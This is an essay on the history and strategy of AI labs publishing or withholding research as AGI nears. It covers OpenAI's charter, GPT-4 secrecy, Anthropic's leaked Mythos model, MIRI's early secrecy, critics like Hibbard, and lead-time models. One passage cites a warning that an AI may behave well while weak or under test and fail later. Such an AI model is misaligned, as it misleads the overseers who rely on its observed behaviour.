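# Openness and secrecy as AGI nears: the AI labs and the early rationalist case for cautious publication

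## What AI labs can keep secret, and who first argued about it

Around 2016, the leading artificial intelligence companies shared a great deal about their new systems, publishing papers on how they worked and sometimes the code. The leading labs of 2026 keep most of their methods secret, and some also hold back their best models. Commercial rivalry explains part of the change. Another part goes back to a debate about what to publish on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A small circle of writers worried about AI's dangers was having this debate before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

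A lab can support openness now and expect to become less open later without contradicting itself. OpenAI took this position early. On a page about its mission, written when it had a staff of 60, the lab described publishing at top conferences and releasing free software tools. It also expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when they raised safety concerns. OpenAI repeated the point in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, when it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

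The two halves of that promise are consistent, because the effect of publishing depends on how close AGI is. Suppose a lab describes a better way of training AI systems twenty years before AGI. By the time anyone comes close, every competitor will probably have found the technique or something better, and the whole field will have benefited in the meantime. A lab that describes a similar improvement a few months before AGI may give a rival that skips the safety tests the last thing it needs. As the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2016, weighing the benefits of sharing against the danger leads to opposite decisions at the two dates.

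The rule doesn't set a date, though, and labs have misjudged the timing. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), recalled that the lab had once been nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and called this "a misplaced worry". He could still imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some of its users' freedom of action for more resilience against AI's risks.

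### The terms of the argument

People disagree about what counts as "close to AGI". OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Matching people at intellectual tasks, another definition, is arguably a lower bar, and neither definition sets an exact threshold. People who agree that labs should become more secretive near AGI can therefore still disagree about whether that time has come.

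Capabilities research makes AI systems more able. Alignment research tries to make them pursue what their designers intend, a goal early writers called "Friendly AI". Most proposals for selective secrecy would hold back capabilities research and share alignment research, which requires telling the two apart. That is often easy, but some techniques belong to both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people's ratings of a model's answers are used to train it further, which makes the model both better behaved and more useful as a product.

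The value of a secret depends partly on how fast AI advances as AGI nears. A hard takeoff is a rise from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability within days or months. Lead time is the number of months the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival. A lab eight months ahead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first, but a lab two months ahead can do this only if its rival also waits. In a hard takeoff, even a short lead might be decisive, because the front-runner's system could be too far ahead to catch by the time the next lab finishes.

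The danger in publishing is generally called an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, from which a capable team can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already in print, because this saves an adversary from searching through countless options.

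Later writers turned the concept into something closer to a procedure. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, compiled a digest of this literature that first asks how large an effect the information could have and how many other people already know it or soon will. If many do, hiding it achieves little, and it is better to work on controlling what people do with it. The digest also notes that secrecy can be reversed later but publication can't. So a lab that "goes closed" can withhold only its future work, because its rivals keep everything it has already released.

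According to the same digest, secrecy slows progress, prevents workers from seeing what their piece is for, and keeps talented people away from a field that looks empty. Bostrom had added that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer from the concealment that the idea is valuable.

### What a lab can open or close

Openness here means releasing research, code, data, model weights, or facts about capabilities and plans. Bostrom distinguished most of these in a 2016 paper. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour. They deserve separate treatment because anyone who has them can run the finished model without repeating the training.

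| What a lab can release | What it includes | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Algorithms, experimental findings, design ideas | Reproduce the approach and improve on it |
| Code | The programs that train and run a system | Skip much of the engineering |
| Data | The text, images and ratings used in training | Train a similar model, or look for faults in the material |
| Weights | The trained parameters of a finished model | Run the model on their own machines and alter it |
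| Safety techniques | Methods of testing, monitoring and control | Apply them to their own systems, or find the holes |
| Capabilities | What a system can do, that it exists, what the lab expects next | Prepare for it, or race to match it |
| Goals and plans | What the lab is aiming at and who decides | Judge the lab and object |

A lab can choose differently on every row. It might release a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model, but never disclose the training data. It can also be partly open on any row. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". He pointed out that even the most open lab of the day fell well short of the maximum, since it could have put always-on webcams and microphones in its offices and let strangers listen to the meetings. Labs may also tell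 an auditor or a paying customer what they won't tell the public.

Much of the later dispute depends on the distinction between method secrecy and capability secrecy, which doesn't follow the table's categories. Method secrecy means withholding how a system is built (its algorithms, code, training details and weights). Capability secrecy means withholding what a system can do, or that it exists.

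OpenAI kept most of its methods secret when it released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discusses the model's abilities, limitations and safety properties. It discloses that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data to predict the next fragment of text. It gives no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, amount of computing, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" without saying how much each reason mattered. It planned to share more with selected third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these considerations.

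Capability secrecy is harder to illustrate, because when it succeeds there is nothing to report. One case came to light by accident in March 2026, when Anthropic was testing an unannounced model, Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post that described Mythos as by far the most powerful model Anthropic had developed and as a serious cybersecurity risk. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing a new model. The secrecy would probably have been brief anyway, since the draft looked like part of a planned launch and some early customers already had access.

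Anthropic officially announced Mythos in April and told the public a good deal about its capabilities, but restricted its use to vetted partners. According to Fortune (2026), the company did not put a model of that class on general release until 9 June. A lab can meanwhile use such a model for its own work, a practice known as internal deployment, whether or not it ever sells access.

Keeping methods secret slows down rivals who want to copy them. Keeping capabilities secret may stop rivals from speeding up in response, but it also leaves governments and the public unaware of what is coming, so a person can consistently favour one kind of secrecy and oppose the other. However, a lab that announces a result but hides the method still reveals to its competitors that a method exists. Bostrom observed in his 2011 paper that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb,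 can make it more likely that somebody else will build it.

### Why AI researchers publish

Secrecy needs a justification in AI partly because the field took its habits from universities. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described the norm that scientific findings belong to the community, and that a scientist's claim on them extends only to recognition and esteem. Scientists earn that recognition by publishing, so someone who keeps a new method secret gets no credit for it and may see another group take the credit a year later.

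Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, kept this norm when companies entered the field. In 2016, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their newest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, public websites for papers that journals haven't yet reviewed. All four had also released machine learning software platforms under open-source licences.

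Idealism played some part in labs' openness, but Bostrom also found self-interested reasons to publish. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers show their skill to peers and future employers. This motive is probably strongest among the most able young researchers, who have the most to gain from being noticed and whom every lab wants to hire. Publishing also lets managers measure in-house work against an outside standard. And a company may lose less by publishing than one would think, because copying an idea takes time and the originator may own something else, such as a product, that the idea makes more valuable. A lab that stops publishing gives up some of these benefits, and its staff lose some of their reputation.

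### The people and organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky had realised by 2003 that aligning smarter-than-human AI with human values would be a problem in its own right. The institute then turned most of its research to that problem.

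LessWrong is a community blog that grew out of posts Yudkowsky began writing in 2006 on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Its readers and writers overlapped with the people around the Singularity Institute and Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. This circle, usually called the rationalist community, never had a single view on secrecy.

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Academics there studied questions about human extinction and advanced AI, and Bostrom wrote his papers on information hazards and openness while he was director.

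In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, the London AI lab that Demis Hassabis co-founded and runs. The lab was close enough to the early safety debate that Bostrom thanked Hassabis and his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, along with Rob Bensinger of MIRI, for their comments on the openness paper.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. According to Fortune (2023), Musk had pictured it as an open-source counterweight to Google's power in AI, and he competed with Hassabis to recruit its research director, Ilya Sutskever. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

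Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. The company makes the Claude models and presents safety as its reason for existing. It competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable systems.

### Outline of events

- 2000: Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- 2006: Yudkowsky begins the blog posts that lead to LessWrong.
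- December 2015: OpenAI launches and promises to encourage publication.
- 2016: Sutskever tells Musk that OpenAI should become less open as AI gets closer, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later made public.
- 2016: Bostrom's paper on openness appears as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute.
- 2018: OpenAI issues its Charter, and MIRI adopts a policy of not disclosing most new research by default.
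- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 and withholds the details of its construction.
- March 2026: A data leak reveals Anthropic's Claude Mythos.
- November 2026: Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

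## Why the Singularity Institute held back ideas about building AI

Yudkowsky first planned to build AI in public. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. He thought the job was too big for any single project with a realistic budget. His plan was for volunteers to write the core as open-source software, as they had written the Linux operating system, and for every good idea the project released to attract more programmers. He expected military nanotechnology to threaten human survival, so he wanted the AI finished by 2010, preferably by 2005. MIRI later recalled that the institute had assumed at its founding that an AI more intelligent than humans would also be more moral, which left little reason to slow anyone down.

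By April 2001 Yudkowsky no longer planned to develop the AI as open source. In a note added to the plan, he explained that a private research team would design the seed AI, partly because he now understood the problem better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had expected. He kept the open-source plan as a fallback in case AI turned out to be harder to build.

In July 2001 a correspondent on a mailing list asked why the institute didn't let volunteers work on its code. Yudkowsky (2001) gave three practical reasons in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, and he didn't mention danger there or in a follow-up later that day. He argued that open source works best for software people already understand, and noted that Linux was not the first system of its kind. Volunteers are also hard to attract before a running program does something impressive, and a general AI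 might need a great deal of code before it could do anything at all. Finally, the early work called for a tightly knit team. In the follow-up, he added that part-time volunteers might write isolated components, but within a closed-source project.

Adrian Tymes doubted that a closed project could work. In an April 2001 message that Arctic Fox (2001) quoted to the list, he told Yudkowsky that, in his experience building complex systems, it was a practical requirement to publish everything, including notes from which a stranger could build the system.

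Safety became a consideration gradually. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length design for a safe seed AI, Yudkowsky considered what a project should do if it found itself in a hard takeoff. He wanted its staff to call the Singularity Institute's specialist on Friendly AI, who should then tell nobody else, including Yudkowsky. But he published the safeguards for anyone to use. One was a counter that tracked how often a program improved itself. If a program that normally made 1,000 improvements to itself a day suddenly made 50,000, it would save its work, shut down and page the programmers. Yudkowsky still had some confidence in his older work on AI itself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw how dangerous they had been.

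### The argument for withholding

Over the following decade, Yudkowsky and his colleagues came to rely on a different reason for keeping quiet. Their emails, essays and interviews contain the pieces of an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A handful of insights may separate existing AI from AGI, so a small group could supply them.
2. Building a safe AGI takes those insights and others besides.
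3. A careless builder can therefore finish while knowing less than a careful one.
4. The first AGI may settle the future before anyone can correct it.
5. An insight that its discoverers keep to themselves will stay out of other hands long enough to matter.
6. The people who keep it to themselves are among the careful ones.

If all of this is true, a careful group that publishes an insight into AGI mostly helps the people it is worried about.

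It was an open question whether a handful of insights would be enough to build AI. In *Re: Is this safe/prudent?* (2003), an August post to Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists, a contributor argued that if a self-improving AI needed some large minimum of complexity, building it would take an effort like the Manhattan Project, perhaps through the Singularity Institute, a popular open-source initiative or "selling out to North Korea". If the minimum was low, enough intelligence or luck would be sufficient. The contributor thought that anyone who believed this and trusted themselves to do it right should work in secret and hope to be first, but that the same advice would suit a megalomaniac.

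The claim that safety takes additional knowledge is clearest in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written during a long debate with Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance. Yudkowsky expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly. Its values might drift until it was intelligent enough to improve itself reliably, and would then freeze in whatever form they had taken. To avoid this, the builders would need deep insight into what they were making.

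Publishing would then favour the careless, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose AGI takes ten insights and safety takes five more. A careful group has found six of the ten, and a careless rival has found four of the same six. The rival needs six more and the careful group needs nine. If the careful group publishes everything, the rival needs only four, while the careful group still needs nine unless readers share useful insights in return. Holding ideas back still has a weakness, because the careful group is behind even when it publishes nothing. It has to work faster than everyone else or hope that they pursue the wrong ideas.

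The institute might not have been able to publish only its safety insights. In a talk at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, Yudkowsky said that most of what people need to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI, not of friendliness as such. On that view, the institute could publish little safety research without also publishing capabilities research.

A hard takeoff matters most to the claim that nobody could correct the first AGI. If AI improves slowly in many places at once, other people will see the early failures, and published ideas give them a chance to fix the first builder's mistakes. Safety might still require extra insights in a slow takeoff, but a careless builder who finished first would not determine the outcome alone.

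Yudkowsky thought his argument would hold even if the takeoff lasted two years. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he considered this whole range narrow. His argument does require one project to pull away from the rest of the world, which he called a local "foom", and to prevent leaks while it does so. In reply to Hanson, he wrote that keeping security for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". But the institute would also have had to guard its insights during the years of research before the takeoff, and a rival could have found the same ideas independently in that time.

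### What the institute kept back

The institute intended to use its insights itself. Yudkowsky summed up its founding idea in a video posted in 2011: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter quoted the video in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk distinguished strategies that need a majority of people to act from local ones, which a single capable group can carry out. Building Friendly AI with a small closed team was a local strategy, and it didn't require anyone outside the team to understand the design.

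By 2011 several people at the institute were speaking openly about its reticence. Carl Shulman, one of its researchers, wrote on LessWrong that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he considered relevant to building AGI. In February, staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that releasing knowledge of general use in building AGI could be dangerous and, according to his notes, "work directly against our mission". Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director later that year, wanted somebody to write a rigorous textbook on Friendly AI, but said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that it shouldn't teach readers to build highly dangerous AI, just as nobody should publish instructions for making an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions.

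It is harder to establish how much the institute had to hide, because many papers were delayed or unwritten for reasons other than secrecy. Yudkowsky took a long time to publish timeless decision theory, his account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its decision. He said this was because explaining the theory would take a long series of posts. Muehlhauser estimated that another 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written" and said the institute lacked people to write them. He also saw little point in academic journals, which delayed publication by between four months and two years and required dozens of hours of revision.

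When Yudkowsky shared open problems in decision theory in blog posts, readers proposed solutions and improved on each other's attempts. The institute took on some of these readers as research associates. Muehlhauser compared this to the Polymath Project, in which mathematicians took 37 days to solve a difficult problem together in a blog's comments. The institute therefore had good evidence that openness sped up its research, at least on topics its staff considered safe to discuss.

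The institute was also far less secretive about the prospect of AGI than about methods. Its Singularity Summits publicised the idea, and according to an account Dai cited, Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. One of Dai's critics doubted that the institute's plan to build AI had sped up the race much, but thought there was a good case that its publicity had. In terms from Bostrom's paper on information hazards, the institute guarded against idea hazards while creating an attention hazard. The same publicity helped to start the field of alignment research, so it isn't obvious that silence would have been better.

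### What secrecy cost

Shulman mentioned Yudkowsky's reluctance while explaining why so few AI researchers appreciated the institute's work. He thought the institute's main problems were recruiting and "the policies of secrecy". A LessWrong reader pointed out that the institute had apparently not gained one full-time Friendly AI researcher from years of blogging, which was done partly to find colleagues. Shulman replied that very talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest and that some were taking PhDs in AI. But there was not much of a core team or research programme for them to join. For comparison, he noted that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

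The institute's academic standing suffered too. The discussion had begun with another reader's complaint that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Shulman named several who had found its work useful, including Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers considered the decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the institute hadn't done more to communicate it to other philosophers. That work had no obvious bearing on how to build a dangerous machine, so keeping it from philosophers did little for safety.

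Donors found the institute hard to judge. Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. When he spoke to its staff the following February, it was spending about $500,000 a year. He said he couldn't tell whether they had the right team, since they had few achievements that outsiders could check, such as patents, publications or commercial products. If they really had rare insights into AGI, he argued, they should be able to profit from them in harmless areas like speech recognition and translation, which would earn money and prestige and test their abilities against something other than their own intuitions. The staff agreed that they needed to prove themselves and said they were trying to publish more in journals, but they were unsure about patents and products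 because of the danger.

Later events gave some support to both sides. Translation turned out not to be a harmless area, because Google researchers introduced the Transformer, GPT-4's basic design, in a 2017 paper on translation. If someone at the institute had made the same discovery in 2011 and sold it as a translation program, they would have given away the kind of insight its staff worried about. But a large company made the discovery, and the institute's silence did nothing to delay it.

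In May 2011, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined Karnofsky for a call with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's donors. According to the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Amodei suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might change people's view of what intelligent systems are like within a few years. He wondered whether the institute's work would still be relevant, and found the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply at all. Karnofsky added that the work would matter only if a hard takeoff happened through a computer rewriting its own source code.

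Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared asking the institute for commercial by-products to demanding that a cure for a terminal disease have other uses. He vouched for the staff's intelligence based on his conversations with them. But when Karnofsky asked what they had produced, Tallinn admitted that he had limited knowledge of their research. He considered their most important contribution by far to be pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which they had done publicly.

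Donors cannot tell whether a group that withholds its research has a breakthrough or nothing, so they have to rely on the word of people the group has confided in. In May 2012 Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had made its case poorly and might be increasing the risk of a catastrophe, and he questioned whether its staff were suited to the task. Muehlhauser read a draft and told him that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong but unanswered "in clear argumentative writing". Secrecy did not excuse the missing answers, because the institute never wanted to hide its reasons for worrying about AI.

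### Hibbard on politics and open source

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected less to the institute's caution than to its belief that it was the right group to be cautious on everyone's behalf. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had written that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable. He trusted instead that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendly AI well. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He also expected corporations and governments, rather than researchers, to make the choices. Corporations would build AIs to pursue profit and governments to pursue power, unless a public movement forced both to accept regulation and an agency to monitor them.

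Hibbard also doubted that anyone could keep an important insight from the powerful. Wealthy organisations would hire the researchers or buy their work, and a government might seize it. He predicted that the dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. This undercuts the case for secrecy regardless of takeoff speed. If the decisive resource is a giant computer, a small team with secret ideas can't win, and its ideas will end up with whoever owns the hardware.

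In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) changed his proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at. He wanted it to work out what humanity as a whole would wish for if people knew and understood more. Supporters of the institute thought this answered fears of a takeover by a small elite, since the AI would give equal weight to every living person. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, wasn't reassured. He thought the institute still planned to build AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Pentagon or the Japanese government could, and he found it hard to imagine that it would succeed. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they publicised their work. He said George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, had faced such a threat in 1977 when he tried to patent an encryption device. Hibbard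 also noted that the government had since more or less given up trying to suppress research on cryptography.

Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) argues that the designers of a superhuman AI act as agents for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and that the usual protection against corrupt agents is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. It also argues that an open design lets many people look for errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would remain friendly as it changed itself, but published proofs often contain mistakes that other mathematicians find.

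Hibbard acknowledged that open source might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent people would have to outcompete them, and that the good AIs would then work to stop the bad ones. He expected democratic governments, which had far more resources than anyone else, to win such a race using an open design. He didn't expect a hard takeoff to prevent this, because he thought AI would improve gradually until it reached human level, and people would become familiar with it through talking computers and household robots. Even after reaching human level, an AI might need years or decades of learning before its intelligence exploded.

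The part about talking computers has held up well. The rest of the answer is weaker because it assumes that the benign builders keep their lead after giving away the design. Hibbard observed that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, can help its owner stop others from developing it. He meant this as a warning about elites who keep AI secret, but the same advantage gives a reckless group that copies an open design a strong reason to hurry. He also cited his own experience of releasing his 3-D visualisation program Vis5D as open source in 1989. None of his fears came true, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

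Defenders of the institute on LessWrong argued against open source on the grounds that people who have the source code can do more than inspect it for errors. One of them, responding to the charge that secrecy meant merely hiding the work and hoping for the best, said there was no tested, peer-reviewed practice for building safe AGI that the institute could adopt instead. He compared its approach to the decades-long US controls on exports of advanced computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc. Another reader asked whether the institute met that standard, or whether a visiting fellow could copy the draft of a seed AI onto a USB stick and leave with it.

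Hibbard's point about checking proofs was harder to answer. Shulman expected a well-chosen team to hold itself to very high standards of proof and to abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. But a team can wrongly believe it has shown that a design is safe. Dai, who had been urging the institute since 2004 to put more effort into warning people about unsafe AI, later compared the problem to cryptography. Researchers there have published security proofs that their colleagues reviewed, only for somebody to find a false assumption years later. A small team working fast and in secret would have had fewer people looking for such mistakes, and its subject was much less well understood. One of Dai's critics still thought that a group with a real, thoroughly checked solution should go ahead. The disagreement is therefore about whether a closed group can check its work thoroughly enough, and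 the record of cryptography suggests that it can't.

### Goertzel and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and prominent advocate of open-source AGI, became the institute's Director of Research in early 2007. According to Hibbard, the institute sponsored an open-source AI project, OpenCog, under Goertzel's leadership. So for a time the institute was helping volunteers write an AGI in public, although its founder wanted a closed team. The simplest explanation is that the staff disagreed. Hibbard thought the institute's leadership was becoming "more diffuse".

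By Hibbard's account, Goertzel suggested during the 2003 argument over Hibbard's critique that much of the disagreement depended on how quickly the singularity would develop. If early AGIs improve slowly, people can learn from them and correct them, and having many people involved helps. Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, in secret or otherwise. He wanted to improve the odds by teaching young AGIs ethics through experience, keeping the first stages of self-improvement slow and under close human supervision, and developing the theory of AGI ethics alongside working systems. An open project would bring in more critics and leave less power with a small group.

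In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky challenged the idea of learning from early systems, warning that an AI may appear to work in the setting where its builders test it and fail when the setting changes. If an AGI behaves well only while it is weak, its builders may draw the wrong lesson from years of friendly interaction with it. This is a serious objection to relying on experience alone, but it doesn't show that a small group would spot the problem sooner than a large one. OpenCog and the institute's planned team couldn't settle the matter either, since neither came close to AGI.

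The institute's relations with its critics improved after 2011. Hibbard records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* that in 2012 it gave him its prize for the best AGI safety paper at a conference in Oxford. That December he became one of its research associates. Yudkowsky also became more willing to share research problems. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) reports that in October 2013 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky he would next describe several open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps starting on Facebook.

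## Why the case for secrecy grows as AGI nears

Before Yudkowsky planned to post open problems on Facebook, people around the institute had argued about how long they could safely keep working in public. In 2012 the subject came up in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the first post in Muehlhauser's LessWrong series on strategy. Muehlhauser hoped to work out which open problems might be dangerous to discuss. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, saw little advantage in restricting most discussions, because so much was already in print. Another reader thought that even making a list of forbidden topics sounded like a bad idea, since the list would draw attention to them.

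### When to stop working in the open

Muehlhauser also relayed the suggestion that a Friendly AI project might resemble the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which pays eminent scholars well and requires no teaching. Wei Dai asked how anyone would keep secrets in such a setting. Muehlhauser answered that the scholars could work only on relatively safe problems, such as defining what humanity as a whole would want from an AI.

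Dai gave two reasons to doubt this. One was that nobody can easily tell in advance whether a problem is safe, and research is hard to stop once it has momentum. He had begun to worry that decision theory was dangerous, and he was having trouble persuading even himself to stop. The other was that the problems are connected. To define what humanity would want, a researcher has to understand what a preference is, which leads to decision theory. Decision theory leads to logical uncertainty, the question of how to reason about facts one could in principle work out but hasn't, such as a distant digit of pi. Somebody who starts with the harmless problem will grow curious about the others. The institute might choose its first researchers for their discretion, but their papers would attract other people, some of whom would publish unsafe results to further their careers.

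Muehlhauser agreed with both points and said Yudkowsky did too. Dai then asked why the institute was letting its research associates publish and promoting lists of open problems. Muehlhauser replied only that open work had benefits as well as costs.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, thought an open project had a better chance of developing the theory quickly, but he called openness "a clearly bad idea towards the endgame", when somebody was close to building the AI. There was therefore probably a best moment to stop encouraging open work. He rated the existing theory as "nil" and concluded that the moment hadn't come. He thought early openness would also help the closed project that came later, by showing when researchers understood the task well enough to begin and by giving gifted young mathematicians a reason to join. The institute's recruiting troubles suggest that he was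 right to worry that a project closed from the start might never get going.

Dai answered that the institute would have to stop encouraging open research well before the closed project began, because interest would keep shifting from safe problems to unsafe ones. He thought the right date depended on how large the open research community had grown, how strong that shift was, and how much influence the institute had over the people involved. He first wrote that the state of the theory had little to do with the timing, then corrected himself and called it one consideration among many.

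He also questioned whether there should be an endgame. He suggested it might be better to wait until people could enhance human intelligence or run detailed emulations of human brains on computers, and leave Friendly AI to those more capable minds. If so, open research in 2012 mainly raised the chance that somebody would build an unfriendly AI first. Nesov conceded that research might increase the danger over any given number of years, but he still defended starting before brain emulation. He recalled estimating that an early start would lower the chance of humanity never solving the problem from 97% to 95%.

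Dai's point about momentum applies most strongly to a community. A company can order its staff to stop publishing, but MIRI had no such power over LessWrong's readers, and it kept encouraging them. According to Open Philanthropy's record of the October 2013 conversation, the researcher Paul Christiano was developing a theory of probability for mathematical statements that had come out of a workshop the previous November. This is very close to logical uncertainty, the last problem in Dai's chain. MIRI's website listed Dai himself for a future workshop, and a reader asked whether he wasn't worried about throwing fuel on the fire.

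### What a late release takes from the leader

Bostrom reached a similar rule in his 2016 paper on openness by considering competition between labs. He argued that if all labs have the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the frontier when somebody builds an AI far more capable than people. The leader will then have less room to be careful.

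His main example is a pause for safety work. Some of this work may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can do it beforehand. If it takes six months and the leading team is less than six months ahead, that team must either skip the work or let a less careful team go ahead. If it waits, it may have no influence on what happens.

A lead also lets a lab accept a worse product for a while. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a lab in a tight race can't use it without falling behind. A lab far ahead might use the slow version until it finds a better method or persuades other countries and companies to prevent anyone from launching the unsafe one.

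The number of competitors matters as well as the distance between them. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab near the frontier has a 10% chance of being willing to proceed without adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is then 27% with three labs and 88% with 20. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to wait.

None of this is much reason to withhold ideas that will have spread anyway by the final stage, so Bostrom thought a project might start open and switch to secrecy at the appropriate time. Sutskever made a similar argument in an email to Musk the same year.

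An example with invented numbers shows how the date changes the result. Two labs are level except for one idea that both need. The front-runner finds it, and the rival would find it on its own 12 months later. A lab with all the ideas it needs takes six months to build a working AGI and another six to make it safe.

Suppose secrecy delays a rival from getting an idea by one year. If the front-runner finds the idea ten years before it finishes building AGI, the rival still gets it nine years before that date. Both labs have the idea in plenty of time, so they finish together whether or not the front-runner publishes. But if the front-runner finds the idea only six months before finishing, the rival doesn't get it until six months after the front-runner's AGI is working, and then needs six more months to build its own. This gives the front-runner a 12-month lead, half of which it can spend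 on safety. If it had published at once, the rival would have finished on the same day, and a rival willing to skip the safety work could have launched first.

| When the front-runner finds the idea | Lead if it publishes at once | Lead if it keeps the idea secret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years before finishing | None | None |
| 18 months before finishing | None | None |
| 12 months before finishing | None | 6 months |
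| 6 months before finishing | None | 12 months |

On these assumptions, secrecy starts to matter 18 months before the finish, because the rival needs 12 months to find the idea and six more to use it. Only ideas found in the last 12 months give the front-runner enough time for all the safety work if kept secret. If the rival could rediscover the idea in three months instead of 12, even the latest secret in the table would give the front-runner only a three-month lead, too short for the safety work. The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly rivals catch up, which researchers have since tried to measure.

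The example assumes that an early idea does not affect the final lead, which makes openness look slightly better than it is. Publishing may speed up the whole field, leaving less time to prepare. Bostrom noted that safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so extra openness might speed up their work less than everyone else's. He thought the effect was fairly weak, because a modest increase in openness would change the pace of AI only modestly.

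The example also assumes that one system decides the outcome. If AI instead improves gradually and no single system ever does, a lab that pauses for six months loses customers and influence, but it can recover. The option to pause is still worth something in that case, though much less than in a hard takeoff.

### How many ideas are missing

Publishing changes who can reach AGI as well as when. In a footnote, Bostrom offered a small model of this, which he called too simple to be realistic. Each researcher comes up with any particular key idea at a rate of *r* per year, and an AGI takes *k* such ideas. After *y* years, a researcher working alone has found a given idea with probability

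*p* = 1 − e<sup>−*ry*</sup>

and has found all of them with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. A group of *n* researchers who share everything finds ideas *n* times as fast. Its probability of having a given idea is

*q* = 1 − e<sup>−*rny*</sup>

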